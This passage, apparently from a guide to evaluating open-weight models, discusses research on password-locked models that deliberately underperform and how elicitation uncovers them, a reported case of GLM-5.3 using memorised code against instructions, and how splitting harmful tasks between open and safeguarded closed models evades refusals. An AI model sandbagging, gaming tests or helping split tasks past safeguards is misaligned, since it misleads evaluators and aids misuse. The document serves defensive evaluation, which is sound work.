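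The password-locking experiments used 10% of the problems to train the weaker model, 40% to install the password lock, 30% to try to remove it and 20% to measure the result. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code and multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. When the task required a long answer, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns much less from a one-letter answer than from a full solution. Training on one subject often unlocked performance on others, even if they had different passwords.

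The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often fell well short of its own hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this weakens conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier version of Claude. Evaluators could face the same problem with any model that is better at a task than the people or models that write its examples.

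A lock added to a finished model may also be unusually easy to remove. In a small artificial task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The researchers didn't try this with full-sized language models.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides password-locked models, they used models with an added defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal calculations behind an answer. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), *The Elicitation Game* found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden capabilities, but steering, which pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction, could not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning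 for evaluations.

Le and colleagues dispute the finding on steering. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the activations. Their method sets the activations to a particular value:

h → h − (h · v)v + t*v

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, v is the direction that separates honest answers from deliberately bad ones, and t* is how far along that direction the activations lie when the model answers honestly. The lock behaves like a switch, so moving the activations too little does nothing. In one model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Moving the activations to 0 recovered only 26% of the hidden performance, and the model unlocked only when they had moved about 60% of the way to +68.

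This method doesn't change any weights, but it did as well as fine-tuning on 11 password-locked models. It also recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden performance in two of the models published by Hofstätter's group, but only 44% in a third. To find t*, Le and colleagues needed examples of the model answering honestly. For password-locked models, they got these examples by using the password, which an evaluator wouldn't have. The method also failed on circuit-broken models.

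Niyigaba and colleagues also tested Hofstätter's models and got much worse results from fine-tuning. They compared fine-tuning with two simple kinds of prompting and with their own method, which finds parts of the model that behave differently when it underperforms and trains only those. The table shows accuracy in percent for two password-locked and two circuit-broken models. In each pair, one was made from a pretrained model and the other from an instruction-trained model.

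| Method | Locked, pretrained | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, pretrained | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
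| Niyigaba and colleagues' method | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On both locked models, either kind of prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin and did about as well as the new method or better. No single method was best on all four models. A developer who relied on fine-tuning alone would have badly underestimated both locked models.

The training examples may explain much of the disagreement. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from a general-knowledge test, while Le and colleagues describe the hidden skill in these models as answering WMDP questions. Taylor and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, found that this difference matters a great deal. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify the underperforming ones. Training on a single correct answer from the affected test fully restored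 the performance of every underperforming model. Training on other tasks or against refusals didn't work.

The failure of refusal training matters especially for open-weight releases, because it means that a helpful-only version may still have capabilities that the test doesn't show. Before accepting a low score, evaluators should fine-tune the model on at least a few correct answers to questions like those in the test, and exclude those questions from the final score. They should also try good prompts and keep the highest score they can reproduce on new questions.

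The second team still identified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved the honest models as well. This is a serious problem for proving that a model is deceptive, but it matters much less for deciding whether to publish weights, because users can train the model too and will get the higher performance whatever its cause. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training.

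## Testing with tools, scaffolding and more computation

Users can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by adding search, a terminal or scaffolding, or by paying for more computation. Evaluators should therefore test their strongest version of the model with every addition that the threat model allows.

### What each addition supplies

Search supplies facts that the model never learned or can't recall. A terminal lets the model run a command, read the error message and correct the mistake, so it doesn't have to write the whole program correctly the first time. Scaffolding can store notes outside the model, which helps when a task produces more text than the model can take in at once. It can also return the model to an earlier point after a failure. More computation allows longer reasoning and more attempts.

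Retries can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model completes each one 80% of the time. If a single failure ends the attempt, the model finishes the task about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). If the scaffold allows three tries at each step, the same model completes each step 99.2% of the time and finishes the task about 92% of the time. This assumes that the model notices when a step has failed, that a failure does no lasting damage and that the tries are independent.

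Additions also affect each other. Search may look useless if the model has nowhere to store what it finds, so an evaluator who tests each addition alone might drop search. Starting with everything switched on and removing one addition at a time is safer. Extra tools sometimes confuse a model, so the full set won't always score highest.

### Search and the Deep Ignorance experiment

Search matters most when a developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data, because the model may be able to look up the missing information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several models from scratch to test how well such filtering works. Most of the researchers came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

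The researchers used a Llama model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Their filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. In the stricter version, they discarded everything the filter had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and removed about half of them. They had trained the classifier to distinguish threat-related biology from ordinary biology, partly on examples labelled by experts. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

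Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on unfiltered data for comparison. The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. They had found that always picking the longest answer would get 46% right, and they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no apparent loss on general tests.

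The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit-breaking. Earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text also quickly undid circuit-breaking, but it restored no threat-related knowledge to the filtered models.

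Each fine-tuning run took about 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two H200 chips), only about four times the budget that Wei and colleagues gave their attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make. The result is therefore better evidence about an attacker with little data than about the well-supplied one OpenAI assumed.

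O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They gave the filtered models the questions "closed-book", with nothing else in the prompt, and "open-book", with the abstract that contained the answer. The models performed well on the open-book version, much better than on the closed-book one. An evaluator who gave only closed-book tests could pass a model that becomes capable as soon as someone connects it to a search engine.

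Unlike filtering, circuit-breaking stopped models from using the abstract even when the answer was in it, but fine-tuning could undo it. The two defences together withstood either attack alone, but none of the researchers' defences withstood fine-tuning a model and also giving it the abstracts. Evaluators should therefore run the fine-tuned version with search, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to browse. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents to the final training phase, but found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

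The open-book test was deliberately easy, as Claude had instructions to write questions that a nonexpert could answer without difficulty after reading the abstract. The result shows that a filtered model can use a relevant passage, but finding the right papers, combining several of them and noticing that one is wrong are harder. The researchers also point out that a person who can search could read the same paper without the model. This is a good objection when the answer is in one abstract, but a weaker one when a task needs hundreds of papers and the user can't tell which ones matter.

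A developer that filters its training data can test the model in stages, by asking it the same questions with no help, with the relevant text supplied and with live search. If the model does well with supplied text but badly with live search, it can use the information but can't find it, and a better search tool or a knowledgeable user might find it instead. More capable models may need less help. Thinking Machines, which is interested in filtering the training data for its own models, warns that general reasoning may let a model work out what the filter removed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too small to settle that question.

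### Building a fair setup

A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluators built a poor agent around it. Evaluators can make a poor agent less likely by starting with a strong public scaffold, whose faults many people have already found and which attackers can also download. They can check their installation by running a model with a published score and comparing the results. They should also confirm that a known solution to each task works in their test environment. Otherwise, a missing program or a broken connection will look like a weakness in the model.

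Evaluators then need to adjust the scaffold to the model and the kind of task. A model that learned to call tools in one format may make constant errors in another. It may also need longer time limits or clearer instructions about when to stop. Evaluators should make these changes on practice tasks and stop changing the setup before they run the test tasks. If they adjust the scaffold after seeing the test results, the final score will be too high for the same reason as in fine-tuning.

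Evaluators can find out how much the scaffold contributes by running two scaffolds with the same weights, tools, tasks and token limit. A large difference between the results suggests that a third scaffold might do better still. When comparing two models, evaluators should spend similar effort on adapting the scaffold to each, because using the same scaffold for both may favour the model it was written for.

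Token limits need to be generous because hard tasks can take a very long time. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes an agent that wrote an attack on QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. The agent, based on OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.2, used 50 million tokens and worked for just over three hours. A limit of 10 million tokens would have stopped it a fifth of the way through, and the evaluator would have recorded a failure. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel and puts the true cost at nearer $150. Evaluators should report the cost of all attempts, including failures.

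No single budget is right for every task, so evaluators should plot the score against the budget. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, has published scores at two budgets for its open-weight GLM models. On a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks with a two-hour budget and 130 with six hours, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, completed 29 and 39, according to MyBigPlunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. These are the company's own figures, and it adjusted the hours for each model's speed. Both models completed more tasks with the longer budget, so 130 is a minimum for the number GLM-5.3 can complete.

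The same figures show how much further training can add. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the two versions share one pretrained model and that all the gains came from post-training. This training more than tripled the number of tasks completed within six hours, while tripling the time limit raised GLM-5.3's total by only a quarter. A developer that gives an agent more time without trying further training may miss the larger increase.

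Test results are hard to interpret when a report omits how much computation the model could use. Thinking Machines says its tests of the Inkling models covered tool use and realistic settings, but its account gives no token limits and doesn't describe the scaffold. Readers therefore can't tell whether the scores would have kept rising with more computation.

### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts show why an agent failed. It may have waited for a command that never finished, or forgotten a password it found an hour earlier because the scaffold had deleted its notes. It may have solved the task but reported the answer in a format the grader rejected. Evaluators can fix these problems and rerun the task. If the agent had the right information and working tools but drew the wrong conclusion, the failure more likely reflects the model's ability.

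If the transcript shows only where the agent got stuck, evaluators can supply the result of the failed step and see how far the agent gets from there. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Firefox confines web pages to a sandbox, and an attacker needs one flaw to take control inside it and another to get out. Mozilla had Anthropic's model look for ways out and let it alter the code inside the sandbox, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. Evaluators can test a later skill this way even if the model lacks an earlier one. This also gives them some warning, since a model that is missing only one step may become dangerous once a user supplies it.

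Transcripts can also reveal successes that overstate a model's ability. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that evaluators had deliberately added to open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model could recall the original program and compare it with the altered one. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to write out memorised code, but it repeatedly did so.

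Disconnecting the test from the internet doesn't remove code that the model memorised in training. To measure how well the model finds flaws in unfamiliar code, evaluators need programs that were written after its training or never published. Results on memorised code still matter, because an attacker could use what the model memorised against popular open-source software.

### What repeated attempts add

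An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable model. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 90. An evaluator who reported only the 5% would understate what a patient attacker could do.

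The attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy when the aim is to read a secret file, because the file either appears or doesn't. It is much harder for someone with 50 different laboratory protocols, of which perhaps two or three would work. If they can't tell which ones those are, they may as well choose one at random, and their chance of success is still about 5%.

Many situations fall in between. Suppose the user has a check that accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

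p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose p, the chance that a single answer is right, is 5%, and a check accepts every right answer. If the check also accepts 10% of wrong answers, an accepted answer has a 34% chance of being right. If it accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the chance rises to 84%. Evaluators should therefore state how a misuser would check the model's work. If the only available check is the model's own judgement, evaluators should have the model choose one of its answers and score that choice.

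The 92% figure also depends on the attempts being independent, which they often aren't. A model may misread the same instruction every time or lack a fact that every solution requires. A live target may block the attacker after a few failures. Earlier attempts can also make later ones more likely to succeed, for example when the scaffold passes on notes about what went wrong.

Averaging over many tasks causes a related error. Each row of the table describes a model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts on 100 tasks.

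| Success rate on individual tasks | Tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% on all 100 tasks | About 92 |
| 10% on 50 tasks, 0% on the others | Just under 50 |
| 100% on 5 tasks, 0% on the others | 5 |

Putting the average into the formula gives the first result whichever model the evaluator has, so it overestimates the benefit of retrying unless all the tasks are equally difficult for the model.

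The same number of successful attempts can mean that a model solved many tasks or only a few. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so 410 attempts would be consistent with ten at each. If every flaw were equally difficult, 50 successes would mean that GLM-5.3 had exploited about 30 of the 41 at least once, but it could also have exploited only five of them, ten times each. Evaluators should publish the number of successes on each task so that readers can tell these cases apart.

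Detecting very rare successes takes many attempts. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws in Firefox into working attacks, at a cost of about $4,000. It succeeded twice, and the attacks worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections.

### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. It used two kinds of test with different budgets. The first was a set of short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that AISI expects would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into.

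| | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 70 tasks at four levels, the hardest for people with ten years' experience | An attack with 32 steps across about 20 machines |
| Budget | 5 attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens each | 10 runs, up to 100 million tokens each |
| GLM-5.2 | About level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 4 months older | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly 7 months older |
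| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About level with Claude Opus 4.5, which is 5 months older | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is 7 months older |

AISI repeated the short-task test with a larger set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed models. This makes it less likely that the earlier, smaller limit had distorted the comparison, but it doesn't show that scores had stopped rising as the limit increased.

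For "The Last Ones", AISI plotted the average number of steps completed against tokens used. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the curve whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. Giving the model the result of that step, or trying another scaffold with the same token limit, would help distinguish between these explanations. AISI also treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has far fewer networks.

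Runs with the same token limit can differ widely in cost. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run V4-Pro 71 times. If the model got past a difficult step in 3% of independent runs, 71 runs would give an 89% chance of at least one success. A ten-run test would see no successes about three times in four. V4-Pro may have no chance of passing the step, in which case the low price doesn't help. Evaluators could report results for equal spending as well as equal tokens.

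AISI thinks its setup "slightly" underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't try to improve their performance with elicitation designed for them. It can't know that the difference is slight without trying this. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, which made the tests easier than a real attack would be. These errors work in opposite directions, but there is little reason to expect them to cancel out.

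### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox fixes

Newer open-weight models have gone further. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises an October report on GLM-5.3 by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before it sends the updated browser to users, and the researchers tested whether the model could use those fixes to attack the version people were still running. The model had to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing for each.

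In *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the model had a few basic tools and the information that was public on the release date. After its first instruction, it worked without further help and chose which flaws to exploit.

That freedom matters when comparing the result with other tests. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 18 Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from 8. A success rate per fix is useful for comparing models, but an attacker needs only one route into each release, so Epoch's measure better reflects the actual danger.

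The six successes weren't independent, either. According to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), each attack relied on the model rediscovering a previously unpublished flaw that let it escape Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla closed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 after Epoch reported it. The result is strong evidence about those six releases, but the model might not succeed against the next six. A similar attack on Chrome failed even after the researchers spent about $100,000, a hundred times the cost of a Firefox attack, though they caution that a better model might succeed.

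A little human help can make such work cheaper. Kumari describes another of Anthropic's tests, in which a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, but Epoch's independent results support the same conclusion. Evaluators who test only fully autonomous agents will miss what a user can achieve by helping the model occasionally.

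Each Firefox attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours. The longest time budget in Z.ai's published ExploitGym results was six hours, adjusted for the model's speed. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a developer that stopped every run after six hours might well have concluded that the model couldn't carry out the attacks.

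## Testing the model together with other models

A user can also combine an open-weight model with a closed model that is more capable but has safeguards. A helpful-only version of the open model will work on any part of a dangerous task. The user can send the harmless-looking parts to the closed model, which then never receives a request it should refuse. When each model is tested alone, the open model may fail because it lacks skill and the closed model may fail because it refuses, so both look safe even though they might succeed together.

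Calling another company's closed model is a kind of tool use, but that company can improve or withdraw the model at any time. The user can also train the open model on the closed model's answers and then do without the closed model.

### How often pairs of models succeeded

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports the main early experiments. It assumes a misuser who has a set of models and a limited number of turns. In each turn, the misuser picks a model and writes a prompt based on all the earlier outputs. The misuser succeeds if an output passes a fixed test. If the set contains only one model, this is an ordinary evaluation of that model.

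The researchers paired Anthropic's Claude 3 models with open-weight language models on two programming tasks: writing code with a deliberate security flaw and writing hacking scripts. They also paired OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 with the open-weight Stable Diffusion to produce nude images. To check that any gain came from combining models, they had single models attempt each task in one go and, where possible, in steps like those the pair used. The table gives success rates in percent, using the better of these two results for each model working alone.

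| Task | Open model | Closed model | Open model alone | Closed model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
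| Nude images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Nude images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Nude images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 54.0 |

Claude 3 Opus refused to write the hacking scripts at least 96% of the time. The two Mistral AI models answered 99% of the time but usually got the script wrong. In a fourth task, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral 7B wrote tweets meant to turn simulated social media users against a politician. The pair's advantage grew from 5% to 33% when the same tweets had to work on two users at once, which suggests that a partner helps more on harder tasks.

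An open model's score when tested alone was a poor guide to its score in a pair. On the flawed-code task, separate tests would have ranked Llama 2 70B as far safer than Mixtral 8x7B, but Llama 2 70B succeeded more often than Mixtral when each was paired with Claude 3 Opus. A strong partner didn't help every model, since the smaller Llama 2 13B reached only 4.0% with Opus.

These models date from 2022 to 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-4 judged the programs, and some that it passed might not work in practice. Jones and colleagues argue that such errors can't explain a jump as large as 3% to 43%. They also didn't try hard to jailbreak the closed models, so on some tasks a good jailbreak might have done better than a pair of models. Their strategies were simple, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what combined models can do.

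A later paper, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), reports smaller gains from pairing a weak model with a strong one on cybersecurity questions than on biology questions. This may be because closed models refused fewer hacking requests, as OpenAI's o3 did in the gpt-oss study. If a closed model already answers, a misuser has less need for an open one. That could change if providers tighten their safeguards.

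The developer of an open-weight model can't count on closed-model providers to block this kind of misuse. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, and none could stop the misuse without blocking too many harmless requests.

### Training the open model on a closed model's answers

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, studied what happens when the closed model contributes only training data. They took open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed, fine-tuned them on a closed model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, and tested them on eight tasks about making or handling chemical weapons. An open model keeps what it learned from those answers even if the provider later cuts off the user's access to the closed model.

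They measured the result as the share of a performance gap that the training closed:

share recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

W is the open model's score before training, F is its score after training, and S is the score of an unrestricted strong model, for which the researchers used a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A result of 0% means training did not raise the open model's score, and 100% means the open model matched the strong model. The result exceeds 100% if F is higher than S.

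Training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards on recovered 38.8% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also trained each open model on its own answers and, separately, on chemistry textbooks, using roughly similar amounts of text. Those models improved little or got worse, so Claude's answers added something that the training procedure and the textbooks didn't. Imitating Claude's style doesn't explain the gain either, since similarly styled answers about less closely related sciences helped much less.

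The size of the gain depended heavily on the grading method. For the figures above, another AI model compared the main parts of each answer with reference answers. When the researchers counted technical keywords instead, the share recovered by Llama 3.3 70B rose to 61.5%. The comparison method is more believable because it agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better in 88% of cases, compared with 75% for keyword counting and 72% for choosing the longer answer. But the comparison method lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted in good answers. Good grading matters because a fine-tuned model can learn to write confident, detailed instructions that contain a fatal error.

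The same open model became more dangerous when it trained on answers from a newer closed model. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't mean that it came close to Claude 4 Opus. The figure is also an average over eight tasks, and Llama recovered about 180% on one of them. If that result came from the same training run, the other seven averaged about 56%.

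The closed model's safeguards reduced the open model's gain by about a third. Llama recovered 50.9% of the gap when the researchers trained it on openly harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 33.7% when they used a matching set of harmless answers. Switching to a newer closed model more than offset this reduction. In another experiment, much stricter filters on the closed model refused nearly all of the researchers' original questions. The researchers still obtained useful answers on other harmless subjects, and the open model gained about as much as it had from a similar model without the filters.

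Training gpt-oss on a stronger model's solutions helped it little in cybersecurity, so the chemistry results can't replace tests in other fields. Kaunismaa and colleagues advise developers of open models to measure the gain from such training before release and to allow for improvements in closed models. Evaluators can measure it during malicious fine-tuning by adding a strong closed model's answers to the training data.

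### Comparing four scores

A high score for a pair shows that the combination is dangerous, but not how much the new open model contributes. An open model that anyone can already download might do just as well in its place. Evaluators need at least four scores on the same tasks to measure the new model's contribution.

| What the evaluators test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| New open model alone | 20% |
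| Outside model alone, with its safeguards on | 5% |
| New open model with the outside model | 45% |
| Best existing open model with the same outside model | 40% |

The pair scores 45%, which is 25 points better than the new model alone, so a developer that tested only its own model would have missed more than half of what a user could achieve. But a misuser can already reach 40% with the existing pair, so the release adds only 5 points. If the existing pair had scored 22%, the release would have added 23 points, and the first three scores would have been the same. How much weight the 45% and the 5 points should each get depends on whether the developer bases its decision on absolute or marginal risk.

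The flawed-code results from Jones and colleagues show a similar pattern with real models. Mistral 7B scored 24.3% alone, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.0%, and the two together scored 49.7%, which is 25.4 points above the better single model. Llama 2 70B with Opus scored 42.7%. If Llama 2 70B had been the best existing open model when Mistral 7B was released, the release would have added 7 points. If Mixtral 8x7B had been the new release instead, it would have added nothing on this task, because both other pairs scored higher than Mixtral with Opus.

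A difference as small as 5 points is hard to measure. If each pair attempts 100 tasks once and the results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. Giving both pairs the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because many tasks will be easy or hard for both. Suppose the new pair alone solves ten of the 100 tasks, the existing pair alone solves five, and both get the same result on the rest. The margin then falls to about 7.5 points. Showing that the new pair is better would still take about 230 tasks with the same pattern.

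As in any comparison of open models, evaluators should put the same effort into preparing the new model and the existing one, and allow each the same number of attempts and calls to the outside model. If they improve only the new model, part of the 5-point difference will come from their own work. They may also need to try several existing open models, since the one that scores best on its own may not work best with the outside model.

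A fair comparison also lets the single model work in several steps, because a pair usually does so and uses more computation than a model answering once. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku's success rate on hacking scripts rose from 3.8% to 10.8% when it worked in steps without a partner. An evaluator who compared a pair only with Haiku's 3.8% would have credited the partner with a gain that Haiku could make alone.

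Human help can also distort the scores. A person who already knows how to do the task can lead any model to the right answer, and a pair of models will then seem no better than a single model. Jones and colleagues avoided this by fixing the strategy in advance and running it automatically. Evaluators who want to include a human user should choose someone who matches the threat model and record what that person contributed.

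The test needs tasks that the outside model would refuse, which OpenAI's harmless stand-in tasks rarely were. Evaluators could instead choose a harmless subject and add a filter that makes the outside model refuse requests about it. This would let them measure how much of the blocked ability the two models recover together, without anyone handling dangerous material. An artificial filter may be easier or harder to avoid than a provider's real safeguards, so a smaller test with the real ones would still be useful.

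The same design works when the outside model supplies training data. Evaluators can train the new open model and the best existing one on the same set of answers from the outside model. They should report the raw scores as well as the share of the gap to the outside model that each recovers, because the share doesn't reflect differences in starting point. Suppose an unrestricted outside model scores 4, and two open models start at 2 and 3. If each recovers 40% of its gap, they end at 2.8 and 3.4, so the second model is more capable even though the shares are equal.

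### Using an unrestricted o3 in place of a pair

As a shortcut in OpenAI's biology tests, Wallace and colleagues measured a helpful-only version of o3 instead of pairing gpt-oss with a closed model. They treated its score as an approximate upper bound on what a misuser could achieve by jailbreaking o3 or by giving it a harmful task in harmless parts. The reasoning is that someone who has to work around o3's refusals shouldn't get more out of it than someone using a version that doesn't refuse.

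This limits what o3 can contribute, but the open model contributes something too. Suppose a task has two independent parts, and the models complete them at these rates:

| | Part A | Part B | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted closed model | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Open model | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Pair, with each part going to the better model | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Although the closed model is better overall, the open and closed models together do much better than the closed model does alone with no restrictions. The closed model's unrestricted score is an upper bound on the pair's score only if the closed model is at least as good as the open one at every part of the task.

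OpenAI's results don't settle whether that was true of o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the test of tacit knowledge and lower on the other three. A one-point lead could be chance, but total scores don't show whether the models failed the same questions. If each model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the number that at least one gets right could be anywhere from 80 to 100. Evaluators can calculate this number from answers they already have. It is the highest score a user could get by choosing between the two models' answers, and only a user who always recognised the right answer would reach it. Two models that build on each other's partial work could still score higher.

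The existing studies don't answer the question either. Jones and colleagues didn't test their pairs against unrestricted versions of the Claude models. In the chemistry study, Llama did better than an unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some tasks, but it had learned from a newer model. Evaluators could test the shortcut directly by adding a fifth score to their comparison, for the helpful-only outside model alone. If the pair scores higher than that model by more than the margin of error, the shortcut underestimates the danger on those tasks.

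OpenAI had little room for such an error in biology. METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, so a pair of models only slightly more capable than o3 might have crossed it. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, so o3 was no longer the most capable closed system. A user could have tried pairing gpt-oss with ChatGPT agent, subject to the agent's safeguards.

Replacing o3 with a helpful-only ChatGPT agent wouldn't have solved the problem. OpenAI already treated that system as High, so the upper bound would have been above the threshold whatever gpt-oss could do. The shortcut measures only the outside model, so its result would be the same for any open model. In the hypothetical comparison, a helpful-only outside model's score of 60% would be a correct upper bound for both pairs but wouldn't measure the 5-point difference between them.

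In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the ordinary o3 because o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. Getting around refusals could therefore hardly have raised o3's score on those tests. Two models with different skills might still have scored higher together, and Wallace and colleagues list combining several language models as one method that could have improved their results.

The shortcut is still useful as a quick first check. If the helpful-only outside model and the fine-tuned open model are both far below the threshold on every skill the task requires, the two together are unlikely to cross it. But only the outside model's developer can supply a helpful-only version. OpenAI had one of o3, while a company that makes only open-weight models would have to ask a competitor for one or jailbreak the public version, which may give worse answers than a helpful-only version would. Someone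 misusing the open model can also choose among several companies' models, so a check against one company's model may miss another that works better with the open model.

### Accounts, permission and records

Pair tests can take a long time even with an ordinary customer's access. In their social media experiment, Jones and colleagues quickly reached the closed model's usage limits because their prompts were so long. OpenAI and Anthropic had given them access to models for the research. Testing a single closed model took days, so they tried only one pair on that task. Measuring four scores with several existing open models and more than one outside model takes many runs, so evaluators should arrange higher limits before a short testing period begins.

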